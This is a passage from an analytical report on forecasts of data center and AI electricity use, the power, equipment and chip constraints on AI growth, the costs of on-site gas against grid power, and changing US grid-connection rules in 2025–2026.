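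That leaves the chips and their software, which can still become much more efficient, but demand for AI is growing far faster than demand for computing did in the 2010s. Between 2010 and 2018, computing output grew about 26% a year and electricity per instance fell about 20% a year, so the two almost exactly cancelled out. Gartner expects AI servers to use 84% more electricity in 2026. If electricity per unit of AI computing also fell by 20% that year, AI computing would have to grow 2.3-fold to match the forecast. Keeping electricity use flat with that much growth would require cutting electricity per unit by 57% in one year.

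Companies may also use the power they save for more computing. Meta, for example, limited the power its chips used and ran more chips with what it saved. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that a breakthrough in efficiency can reduce the energy each task needs while speeding up adoption, which makes forecasts less certain in both directions.

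Masanet and colleagues did not expect the flat period to last indefinitely. They calculated in 2020 that the remaining efficiency savings could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of computing demand after 2018, if governments and industry kept pushing for efficiency. At the growth rate of the 2010s, that doubling would have taken about three years. Arman Shehabi and Sarah Smith, who documented the flat period with Masanet, also worked on LBNL's 2026 report, which forecasts that American use will more than triple between 2024 and 2030.

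### Forecasts that were too low

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) underestimated growth in 2016, when it projected that American data centers' electricity use would stay about flat. The load instead tripled over a decade, according to the lab's announcement of its 2024 report.

Some recent forecasts proved too low within months. In June 2025, 451 Research expected American data centers to need 58 GW of grid power by the end of that year. S&P Global, which owns 451 Research, estimates that they actually needed 64.4 GW, 11% more. They had needed about 51.5 GW at the start of the year, so the forecast implied growth of 13%, about half the 25% in S&P Global's estimate. Because the outcome is the firm's own estimate, part of the difference could come from finding sites it had previously missed.

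By April 2026, 451 Research had raised its forecast for 2030 from 117.1 to 183.2 GW, an increase of 56% in ten months. About a fifth of the increase comes from a higher starting point, and the rest comes from raising expected growth from 15% to 23% a year. Chris Taylor, who runs the battery developer GridStor and would benefit from high demand, told S&P Global he would "take the under", meaning he would bet on a lower figure.

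The consulting firm McKinsey raised its forecast of American data center capacity twice in 2024. Xie and colleagues compare the March, September and December versions, each higher than the last through 2030. They call this "forecast drift" and stress that the increases reflect new information, not capacity that developers built between the publication dates.

A higher forecast for 2030 doesn't prove that the previous one was too low, because 2030 hasn't happened yet. Forecasters also follow the same announcements and requests for grid connections, so they can all make the same mistake. A developer may ask several utilities for power before choosing a site, and planners who add up the requests then count the same project several times. Xie and colleagues point to the queues for new wind, solar and battery projects, where fewer than a quarter of projects have historically reached operation.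 It is unknown how much double counting there is in 451 Research's or McKinsey's figures.

In slides for LBNL in January 2025, Smith estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023 and projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. Smith and colleagues have since lowered LBNL's estimates for past years slightly, and their estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 is at the low end of what the earlier report had projected. The main reasons are lower reported shipments of GPUs in 2023 and 2024 and new assumptions about the power that inference servers draw.

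Their forecast for 2028, 464 TWh, is still near the middle of the old range, although many of the numbers behind it changed. The researchers raised expected shipments of all servers in 2028 by 20%, and added newer chips that draw more power and custom AI chips, which the earlier report had left out. They also halved the assumed utilization of inference servers and used a much lower forecast of accelerator shipments, which largely offset the increases. A total can therefore stay the same even when its parts are badly wrong, so the fact that the IEA's projection for 2030 has barely changed since 2025 doesn't show that its assumptions were right.

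### Errors one, two and five years ahead

An error of about 10% seems ordinary when forecasting the total for the year ahead. 451 Research's forecast was off by 11% over six months, and Gartner changed its total for 2026 by about 8% between its last two forecasts. Ten percent of Gartner's 565 TWh is 57 TWh, almost half the growth it expects this year.

Forecasters looking two years ahead can still rely partly on orders and construction. In January 2025, Smith told a conference that this kind of evidence could support forecasts for three to four years. Smith and colleagues now put the horizon for chip orders at only six months to two years. Gartner's forecast for 2027 falls within that horizon, but between November and June Gartner raised its total for that year by about 15% and its figure for AI servers by about half. If Gartner reversed the increase for AI servers, its forecast for them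 in 2027 would be 172 TWh, less than the 200 TWh it expects for conventional servers. AI servers could use less than conventional servers that year only if Gartner's estimate for 2026 is also too high, because the AI servers installed by the end of 2026 would otherwise use more than 200 TWh in 2027.

In a five-year forecast, the choice of data can matter as much as the method. The IEA's 2025 projection and LBNL's 2026 report use broadly similar methods, but LBNL's figure for US data center electricity use in 2030 is about 50% higher. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about future shipments of servers and accelerators.

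Long-range forecasts have been both too high and too low. Forecasters in the 2000s expected fast growth to continue shortly before it slowed, and LBNL in 2016 expected electricity use to stay flat shortly before it began to rise. Today's forecasters again expect fast growth to continue. 451 Research raised its forecast for 2030 by a factor of 1.56 in ten months. Dividing and multiplying Gartner's 1,200 TWh by the same factor gives a range of roughly 770 to 1,870 TWh. The IEA's projection of about 1,000 TWh is well inside that range, so the record gives little reason to prefer either organization's number for 2030.

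## Whether electricity supply limits AI growth

In Gartner's June release, Wang says AI capacity is "now constrained by power availability". Gartner also expects consumption to pass 1,200 TWh in 2030 and warns that the grid won't be able to meet "the demands of future data center construction".

The warning about 2030 is puzzling, because data centers can use 1,200 TWh that year only if suppliers generate and deliver that much electricity.

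### How use could pass 1,200 TWh during a shortage

The 1,200 TWh may be how much electricity data center operators will want, and more than they will get. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley analysts expect American developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they need to run the chips sold in that period. If a third of the worldwide growth that Gartner forecasts from 2025 to 2030 also went unsupplied, data centers would use about 949 TWh in 2030, almost exactly the 950 TWh that the IEA projected in April. The match is partly luck, since Morgan Stanley's estimate covers one country and a shorter period.

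Gartner's forecast already allows for shortages and delays, according to Tom's Hardware, and its yearly figures are consistent with that. Gartner expects AI servers' electricity use to rise by 80 TWh in 2026 and 83 TWh in 2027. A limited supply of chips or power would tend to produce similar increases each year by restricting how much companies could add.

On-site generation could also make up the difference, because Gartner's warning covers only the grid. The IEA expects data centers to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States. It calculates that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than a site's demand, so these plants could serve about 9 to 21 GW of demand. If that demand were constant all year, they would supply 77 to 182 TWh, or 6% to 15% of Gartner's total.

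S&P Global's *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026) implies a similar amount for the United States. It forecasts that on-site power will meet about 25% of new data center demand by 2030, and that American data center capacity will grow from 62 GW in March 2026 to 152 GW in 2030. A quarter of that growth is about 22 GW, so the grid would still have to supply most of the increase.

The world should be able to generate enough electricity for data centers. Gartner expects them to use 753 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, while the IEA expects total world electricity use to grow by 1,030 TWh in 2026 alone. But a power plant in one country usually can't supply a data center in another, and even within a country, the transmission lines between regions may be at capacity. Data centers worldwide could therefore use more than 1,200 TWh while developers in regions with crowded grids wait for power.

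Gartner most likely means that data centers will use about 1,200 TWh, perhaps a tenth of it generated on site, and that companies will want to build more than the grid can serve in some places. It compares grid supply with the needs of "future data center construction", not with the 1,200 TWh. Tom's Hardware instead describes a shortage that begins once consumption passes 1,200 TWh. Gartner's release does not explain why a shortage would start at that level, and Wang says power is already a constraint in 2026.

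### Power plants, power lines and grid connections

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it across a region, and substations lower its voltage for local use. A data center also needs an approved grid connection. A shortage at any of these stages can delay a project, even if the others have plenty of capacity.

In the United States, S&P Global identifies a shortage of transmission and substation capacity, rather than of power plants, as the main barrier. Developers have responded by planning about two-thirds of new data center capacity outside established centers such as Northern Virginia, in places where the grid has more room. Building elsewhere would help much less if the whole country were short of generation.

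Generation could become the next limit. S&P Global warns that unrestricted data center growth could leave the United States short of power by 2028. It expects supply to tighten sooner in the regions served by PJM and ERCOT. PJM operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, including Northern Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers. ERCOT operates the main grid in Texas.

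PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) points out that PJM's forecast of demand for 2028–29 rose by about 2 GW, largely because of data centers, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new supply for that year. The paper also cites a warning from the chief executive of the utility Exelon that regions short of capacity could face rolling blackouts as early as 2027.

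In 2025, the Texas grid operator ERCOT forecast that data centers for AI and cryptocurrency mining would add 33 GW of demand by 2031, which is 36% of the grid's record demand of 91 GW. Developers have planned around 100 GW of data centers in the state. They will probably not build all of it, but speculative requests to connect to the grid still cause delays, because grid operators have to study them alongside the serious ones.

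### Turbines and transformers

Orders for the turbines used in gas-fired power plants rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Crosier and colleagues put the wait for a new turbine at five to seven years. A turbine ordered in December 2026 would arrive between late 2031 and late 2033, too late to supply any of the electricity Gartner forecasts for 2030. New gas plants that run by 2030 will need turbines that developers have already ordered, or smaller generators that manufacturers can deliver sooner.

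The turbine shortage affects on-site power plants as well as those that supply the grid. The IEA therefore thinks large data centers may not open faster by generating their own power.

Transformers, which raise or lower voltage, are another possible bottleneck. Both substations and data centers need them, so a missing transformer can delay a developer who already has access to a power plant and a transmission line. The IEA expects the power density of AI servers to rise fourfold between 2025 and 2027, which will put more pressure on the makers of transformers and power electronics. Some of this equipment depends on materials from a few producers, notably in China, and trade restrictions have already affected the minerals used in advanced power electronics.

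### Why higher prices may not bring enough power

A shortage normally raises prices, and higher prices encourage companies to build more power plants. Crosier and colleagues use a simplified model of the Texas market to show why this may not happen fast enough. In the model, the price settles where demand equals supply:

Ordinary demand × F₁(price) + data center demand × F₂(price) = supply

F₁ and F₂ are the fractions of their usual demand that the two groups keep at a given price. Both equal 1 at the starting price of $30 per megawatt-hour and fall as the price rises. Ordinary demand starts at 55 GW and grows 3% a year, while data center demand starts at 8 GW and grows by 6 GW a year. The table shows the results for 2031, six years after the start.

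| Supply added each year (GW) | Price in 2031 ($ per megawatt-hour) | Revenue of all power plants ($ million per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 42 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 35 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 27 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 20 | 2.6 |

Keeping the price at $30 would take about 7.8 GW of new supply a year. But power plant owners as a group earn more if they add only 3 to 6 GW, because each new plant lowers the price that all the others receive. An owner with many plants therefore has a reason to build less. This effect is weaker when many owners compete, since each bears only part of the loss. Long construction times and uncertain forecasts of data center demand also discourage investment.

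The model assumes that data centers are less sensitive to price than other customers. If the price doubled from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour, data centers would use 44% less electricity and other customers would use 75% less. The researchers chose these percentages for illustration, but the cost of a data center suggests that AI companies would accept high prices. Using 1 GW constantly for a year would cost about $526 million at $60, or $263 million more than at $30. That increase is small compared with the cost of building and equipping a gigawatt of computing capacity, which Bryant puts at tens of billions of dollars. Delays in getting electricity are therefore more likely to limit AI than its price.

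### The 75 projects worth $130 billion

In its article on Gartner's forecast, Tom's Hardware says over 75 data center projects, together worth $130 billion, were "blocked" early in 2026. The figure appears in a sentence about strain on regional grids, so readers could easily think the projects failed for lack of power.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American data center projects that local opposition "blocked or delayed" between January and March. Data Center Watch is a small research firm that tracks such opposition and sells the project-level data. Its public summary doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, which companies may still build.

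Press reports changed the description. Fortune (2026) wrote that the projects had been "delayed or cancelled". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026) says opponents had "successfully blocked" them, but the text below it says "blocked or delayed". Tom's Hardware's later article on Gartner's forecast did not mention the delays.

The count is still evidence of a serious obstacle. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) gives a total of $156 billion for 2025, so opponents affected almost as much investment in one quarter as in the whole previous year. Fortune reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same quarter. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a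 statewide ban.

A tight power supply can also stop a project through local opposition, even where the utility could have connected it. Residents often object because they expect to pay for new power lines and plants through their bills. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the region's December 2025 auction to data centers due to open in 2027 and 2028.

Bryant cites a broader count by the research firm Currence, which found that half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 have yet to break ground. He lists shortages of equipment and labor, slow permits, local opposition and long waits for grid connections as causes of delay, but the count doesn't show how many projects each one held up. Inexperience may also contribute to the delays. According to the research firm BloombergNEF, companies that have never built a data center are responsible for almost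 half of the planned American capacity.

### Memory and chips

Chip makers can't meet demand either. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said customers' forecasts implied that the company's revenue would double in its next financial year, but that limited supplies would hold growth to about 70%. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that memory chips were the biggest constraint. Some companies that install Nvidia systems told Martin deliveries could take up to a year.

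Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast to about 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Analysts expected revenue of $411 billion this financial year. Doubling that would bring in $822 billion, while 75% growth would bring in about $719 billion. If customers' forecasts haven't changed, Nvidia will be unable to meet about $103 billion, or 13%, of demand.

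Demand for AI chips may be lower than it appears, because buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, just as developers request more grid connections than they will use. Nvidia also benefits when investors believe that only supply limits its sales. But rising memory prices are harder to explain without a real shortage, and the IEA expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

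Morgan Stanley's analysts see the opposite problem, writing that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". Both accounts can be right if they refer to different times. A company may wait months for chips today and lack the power to run all the chips it can buy in 2028. The shortfall Morgan Stanley describes also covers only the United States, while Nvidia sells worldwide.

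Nvidia raised its forecast in November, but buyers would probably be cutting their orders if chips were already going unused for lack of power. Bryant notes that Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data center opens, so delays at its sites should soon affect its purchases. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers got Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous one, which suggests that they had sites with power ready for it.

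Companies can also add computing capacity without using more electricity. BloombergNEF suggests replacing older chips in existing data centers with newer models, which do much more work per kilowatt-hour. An electricity shortage would then limit AI's electricity use more than its computing capacity. It would also increase demand for new chips, making the chip shortage worse.

The IEA judges that faster growth before 2030 has become less likely because of shortages in both energy equipment and advanced chip manufacturing, as well as slow planning systems.

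### Whether companies can keep paying

Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment, was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. It still plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also used up more cash in the latest quarter, and its shares fell sharply after it reported weaker growth than analysts expected.

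Amazon raised its investment plan in July and kept it there in October, so money doesn't yet appear to be its main limit. Smaller developers depend more on lenders, who are becoming more selective as borrowing costs rise. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has contracts for 8.8 GW of data centers. It has started building only a fraction of that, and none of its data centers are operating.

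Delays in getting power or equipment can make financing harder. Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centers, has a $44.6 billion contract to supply computing to Anthropic. If Nscale misses its delivery dates, Anthropic may be able to end the contract without paying compensation, according to Bryant. Lenders to such a project therefore have to consider both whether the turbines and transformers will arrive on time and whether demand for AI will last.

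### What Amazon says about power and chips

Amazon has discussed its limits repeatedly since mid-2025. On an investor call that summer, it called power "the single biggest constraint", in remarks reproduced by TipRanks. It also mentioned occasional shortages of chips and server parts. CRN's *Amazon Q2 2025 Earnings* (2025) adds that Amazon sometimes got fewer working servers than expected when it started producing a new type.

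By October 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was less definite. He said on a call that "maybe the bottleneck is power" for the industry and that it might later move to chips (Amazon, 2025). Amazon had added 3.8 GW of capacity in the previous year and was "not constrained in any way" in buying from Nvidia.

In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that Amazon had added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 but still couldn't meet all the demand. He didn't say in the letter whether a shortage of power or chips was the cause. Two large customers had asked to buy all the 2026 capacity of Graviton, Amazon's own CPU, which shows that demand exceeded supply for ordinary computing too.

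By July 2026, the cost of components had become a larger problem. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that higher prices for memory and other parts added $20 billion to Amazon's investment plan for the year. Jassy expected capacity to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027. Yet according to Fortune (2026), Amazon was still on schedule to double its power capacity between 2025 and the end of 2027, the timetable Jassy gave in October 2025.

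In October 2026, Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, a rate of roughly 2.3 million a year. If each chip were rated at 700 watts, like an H100, a year's worth would need about 3.9 GW, including Epoch AI's allowance for other equipment and cooling. Amazon added the same amount of capacity in 2025, so its chips and its power supply may be growing at similar rates. The estimate is rough because Amazon uses several kinds of chips and intends to add power faster than before.

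These statements support Wang's claim that power constrains AI capacity, but not the idea that it is the only constraint or always the tightest one. Amazon is also better placed than most companies because it can reserve power years ahead and design its own chips, so power may limit a smaller developer without a grid connection even when it doesn't limit Amazon.

### The prediction that power would constrain 40% of AI data centers

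In November 2024, Gartner predicted that 40% of existing AI data centers would be "operationally constrained by power availability by 2027". The public release doesn't define the phrase or describe a way to test the prediction. It also doesn't specify whether "by 2027" means the start or end of that year.

The result would depend heavily on how "constrained by power" is defined. Meta's 150 MW site runs its chips below their maximum power to fit more of them into a fixed supply. Under a broad definition, that site is constrained by power, and so is almost any data center that uses its full connection. A narrow definition might include only sites where operators switch off or slow down installed servers because they can't get enough electricity, even though this reduces the total work the site can do.

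Gartner's 40% prediction is about existing AI data centers, and the other figures don't test it because they don't measure how many of those lack power. Currence's figure and Data Center Watch's 75 projects concern data centers that companies want to build, and Morgan Stanley's estimate compares future electricity supply with future chip sales.

Gartner analyst Bob Johnson also predicted in the same release that power shortages would limit the growth of new data centers from 2026. The evidence from S&P Global and Morgan Stanley supports this prediction, at least for the United States. Testing the 40% figure would require asking a representative group of operators how much installed equipment they had to switch off or slow down for lack of power, and for how many hours a year.

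## How companies compete to secure electricity

In Gartner's June release, Wang calls power security "the new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins". A company can add AI capacity only as fast as it gets electricity, and the price of that electricity affects its margin, the share of revenue left after costs. Gartner gives no figures for either effect.

Companies usually combine several ways of getting electricity. A contract with a power plant, for example, can fix the price for decades but doesn't connect the data center to the grid.

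### Sites that already have power

The quickest option is usually a site with a working grid connection, or one beside an existing power plant. S&P Global tracks 134 projects that would put a data center and its power supply on the same site. Grid electricity is also usually the cheapest. Large industrial customers pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour in some American states, including Texas and Louisiana, according to the IEA.

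A pause in Texas shows the value of connecting early. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data center connections until the state had audited the projects waiting to connect. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports in *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) that customers had requested 474 GW of new power, about 90% of it for data centers. The total is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand.

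The Texas governor's audit covered between 250 and 300 projects, most of them data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott's data center construction pause will take 'several months'*. The grid operator, ERCOT, aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Data centers already running kept their connections.

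In March, Texas regulators proposed a non-refundable connection fee that would have discouraged speculative requests. In September, they dropped the fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026).

### Purchase contracts and nuclear power

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular plant. It makes the buyer's costs more predictable and helps the plant's owner borrow money. The electricity normally travels over the public grid, so the contract protects a company's margins more than it speeds up the opening of its data center.

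Technology companies signed around 40% of the world's corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. Data center companies' renewable contracts now cover the equivalent of almost half the industry's electricity use. But that comparison uses annual totals, and a data center with a solar contract still needs another source at night.

Nuclear plants suit data centers because they run day and night. In 2025, Meta signed a 20-year deal to buy nuclear power from the American company Constellation. AI-related companies signed contracts for 7.1 GW from existing nuclear plants between 2024 and early 2026, according to the IEA. If those plants ran 90% of the time, they would produce about 56 TWh a year, or a tenth of what Gartner expects all data centers to use in 2026.

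Buyers commit to these contracts for up to 25 years, but the terms are often secret, so outsiders can't tell how much extra buyers pay for a steady supply. A contract with an existing plant adds electricity to the grid only if the money helps the owner restart the plant, upgrade it or keep it open longer.

New reactors will take longer. Data center companies' agreements for small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, grew from about 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW at the end of 2025. Meta, for example, has an agreement with the developer TerraPower for eight of its Natrium plants. Most such agreements don't yet have firm financing, and the IEA expects the first projects around 2030.

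S&P Global estimates that hyperscalers' nuclear deals since 2024 total about 30 GW. Most of that capacity has yet to be built, if the IEA's count of contracts with existing plants is right.

### Gas plants at the data center

A developer that can't get a grid connection soon enough can generate its own electricity, usually with natural gas. The largest data center to use on-site generation as its main source is in Tennessee. Its operator installed more than 400 megawatts (MW) of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then used them less once the site had a 150 MW grid connection and a 150 MW battery. The turbines let the data center start operating before the grid connection was ready, and many developers now hope to do the same.

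Replacing the grid permanently is harder. Data centers typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance, so the IEA calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% spare capacity.

Suppose a 1 GW data center uses 100 MW turbines that fail independently. The table shows how often fewer than the ten needed would be available, and what the turbines would cost at the IEA's figure of $2,000 per kilowatt.

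| Availability of each turbine | Turbines installed | Time with fewer than ten available | Cost of turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 40% of the year | $2.0 billion |
| 95% | 14 | about 4 hours a year | $2.8 billion |
| 85% | 18 | about 4.5 hours a year | $3.6 billion |

Batteries and diesel generators would have to cover the remaining hours. Extra turbines also don't help if the gas pipeline fails, because they all depend on the same fuel.

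The spare turbines make the electricity expensive. The IEA estimates that it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour at 85% availability, including construction. In Europe, where gas costs more, the range is $190 to $300, while industrial customers on the grid pay about $150 on average. This helps explain why developers plan to build most on-site gas plants in the United States.

Long waits for turbines can also cancel out the time saved by avoiding the grid. The IEA's satellite tracking covers 63 planned plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, construction had not started on 75% of that capacity, compared with nearly 90% a year earlier. Developers were preparing land for 10% and had put up visible structures for another 11%, while the completed share stayed at 5%.

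The IEA forecasts 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030 and estimates that on-site projects will cover 6% to 13% of the growth in American data center capacity, well below S&P Global's 25%. Few projects are under construction, which supports the IEA's estimate. Developers would have to start many more plants soon to reach 25%.

### Batteries and flexible connections

Data centers can make better use of a limited electricity supply by charging batteries when the grid has power to spare and using them during the busiest hours. The IEA expects battery capacity at data centers, excluding short-term emergency backup, to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to 20–25 GW in 2030. It also reports that a data center operator recently signed an agreement for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record.

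A battery's cost depends heavily on how long it has to supply power. Replacing 25 MW of grid power for four hours takes 100 megawatt-hours of storage, and replacing it for eight hours takes twice as much.

Another reason sites with their own gas plants need batteries is that demand can rise faster than turbines can increase their output. In one case, demand from a group of AI computers rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical 100 MW turbine of the kind developers prefer would take about half a minute to increase its output by that much.

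A data center can also get an earlier connection by agreeing to use less electricity when the grid is short of power. In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, ordered PJM to offer such a service to data centers beside power plants. According to FERC (2026), these customers can use the grid before PJM's member utilities finish the upgrades needed for full service. This interim service is "non-firm", meaning PJM can interrupt it.

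PJM must also offer two services based on a contracted amount of power, one firm and one non-firm. FERC set some of the rates and conditions for all three services in June 2026, according to the law firm blog Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

An AI company may give up very little by being flexible about its electricity use. A site that switched off a quarter of its computers for 100 hours a year would lose about 0.3% of its annual computing. Slowing the chips down instead could reduce the loss further, because power use falls faster than performance, as it did in Meta's simulations. Cuts are harder for services that must answer users immediately, unless the operator can send requests to another site. Unplanned outages are much worse than planned cuts because they can ruin long training runs.

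### Whether price or delay costs more

This example compares the price of electricity with the cost of waiting for it at a 100 MW AI site. The site would use 613,200 megawatt-hours a year if it drew 70% of its capacity on average, as the IEA assumes for data centers. The table uses the low American grid price and the middle of the range for on-site gas.

| | Grid | On-site gas |
|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt-hour | $60 | $200 |
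| Electricity cost per year | $37 million | $123 million |

On-site gas therefore costs the site $86 million more each year.

The site's revenue is harder to estimate, but its construction cost gives some idea of how much it must earn. The IEA expects $3.9 trillion of investment in data centers from 2026 to 2030, 80% of it for computing equipment and other non-energy items. It expects their annual electricity use to rise by 465 TWh over roughly the same period. Dividing the non-energy investment by that increase gives about $6.7 billion per TWh of added annual use, or $4.1 billion for this site.

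To recover that cost in five years, the typical life of an AI server, the site would need about $823 million a year in revenue. Adding electricity at the grid price brings the total to $860 million. The estimate leaves out staff, interest and profit, so actual revenue could be higher. But some of the investment the IEA counts replaces old servers rather than adding new ones, which inflates the estimate.

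A one-year delay would postpone or lose about $860 million in revenue, ten times the extra annual cost of on-site gas. If the company had already bought its servers, it would lose most of that value because they would age without producing revenue, so paying for gas would clearly be better than waiting.

If the company hadn't yet bought the servers, it would postpone most of its costs as well as its revenue. At an illustrative profit margin of 20%, it would lose about $172 million in profit, equal to two years of the extra cost of gas. A company that buys its servers late, as Amazon does, can limit its losses if it learns of a delay early enough.

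An outside estimate of the cost of delay in Texas is lower still. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF expected the audit to cost projects up to $15 billion, or about $30 million per 100 MW. If that estimate covers the roughly four months ERCOT planned for the audit, a full year's delay would cost about $90 million per 100 MW, almost the same as the extra cost of gas. Many of these projects were probably at an early stage, with few servers waiting for power.

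So delay costs more than expensive electricity when a site is nearly ready, but the difference can disappear for projects at an early stage. The comparison also depends on how long a site uses gas. After ten years, the extra cost would equal the $860 million in revenue from one year. Using gas for only one year could cost much more than $86 million, because the $200 price spreads the cost of the turbines over many years. A developer can recover some of that cost by selling the turbines or keeping them as backup.

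Gartner's claim about scaling is therefore stronger than its claim about margins, though electricity prices do affect margins. In this example, electricity costs 4% of revenue at the grid price and 14% with on-site gas, so two companies that charge the same for computing could have margins ten percentage points apart.

### What Gartner's advice can save

Gartner advises managers to improve efficiency, secure grid access, invest in better cooling and use edge computing, but doesn't estimate how much any of these would save.

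Cooling and other infrastructure account for 195 of the 565 TWh that Gartner forecasts for 2026, so better cooling can save at most 35% of the total, and less in practice because no data center can eliminate all its overhead. Older sites can save more. Lowering PUE from 1.55 to 1.3 at an older data center would cut its electricity use by 16%, while a new AI site that went from 1.14 to 1.10 would save only 3.5%, or about $1.3 million a year for the 100 MW example. The new site could instead use the saved power to run 3.6% more computers on the same grid connection.

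Efficiency improvements in software and chips could be much larger. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. However, newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. A company that replaced simple queries with tasks that used a thousand times more energy would need three years of tenfold improvements to return to its original energy use.

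Companies can save some electricity immediately by switching off servers they don't need. An idle H100 server like the one at Brookhaven uses about 16,000 kilowatt-hours a year before cooling. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $1,000, far less than the value of putting the server to work.

Securing grid access could save the 100 MW site $86 million a year compared with on-site gas, though it would not reduce electricity use. Most companies run far smaller sites or rent computing from cloud providers, so they would benefit mainly from checking that a provider has enough power before signing a contract.

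Edge computing means processing data close to where people or machines produce it, such as in a shop or factory. It can ease pressure on crowded grids by spreading demand over many small sites, and it reduces the amount of data sent over networks. But it mainly moves demand, and it could increase total electricity use because small sites often cool servers less efficiently than large data centers do. It is also unsuitable for training the largest models, which requires thousands of closely connected chips.

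### The United States and China

In November 2025, Gartner expected the United States and China to account for more than two-thirds of data centers' electricity demand. It judged China "better positioned" than the United States, citing more power-efficient servers and better infrastructure planning. Gartner published no measurements to support its claim about servers, whose efficiency depends on how much computing they do as well as how much power they draw.

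Some indirect evidence supports the claim about planning. Developers worldwide plan more than 100 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, but only about 13 GW is outside the United States, according to the IEA. This suggests that developers in China have less need to bypass the grid. Differences in gas prices could also explain part of the gap, as they do in Europe.

The American grid also faces a larger adjustment than China's. Gartner expected data centers' share of American electricity use to rise from 4% in 2025 to 7.8% in 2030, and expected more moderate growth in China. China also has an advantage in equipment, because American developers depend partly on Chinese materials for power electronics.

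However, the United States has more data center capacity than China, both operating and planned, according to S&P Global. China may find it easier to supply each new data center while the United States still builds more of them. AI capacity also depends on access to chips, investment and customers, so better power planning alone doesn't mean that China will gain more of it.

### New rules for large users

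American rules for connecting data centers are changing quickly. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose new ones. It asked them to address slow connection studies, the division of costs, data centers with their own power plants, and services for customers that can reduce their electricity use. ERCOT, the Texas operator, was not among the six.

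These orders did not themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). The operators have since filed their responses. PJM proposed studying requests from large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). A joint study could show where a new plant would make room for a data center, but it wouldn't speed up power line construction.

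On 9 October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan that would have let PJM cut power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision leaves developers in PJM's region unsure whether they will get better treatment if they bring their own power supply.

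Texas has gone further in setting conditions for large users. A June 2025 law requires users of 75 MW or more to disclose information about their projects and reduce their electricity use in certain circumstances, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Flexibility there is therefore partly a legal duty, as well as something a data center can offer in exchange for a faster connection.

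Governor Abbott also directed in June 2026 that data centers must pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In August, he paused grid connections. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again by 18 November. Those permits are separate from approval to connect to the grid.

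Local governments set limits too. In September, the board of Loudoun County, in the heart of Northern Virginia's data center district, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Such restrictions may benefit companies with approved sites, because competitors can't easily build nearby.

### The dispute over household bills

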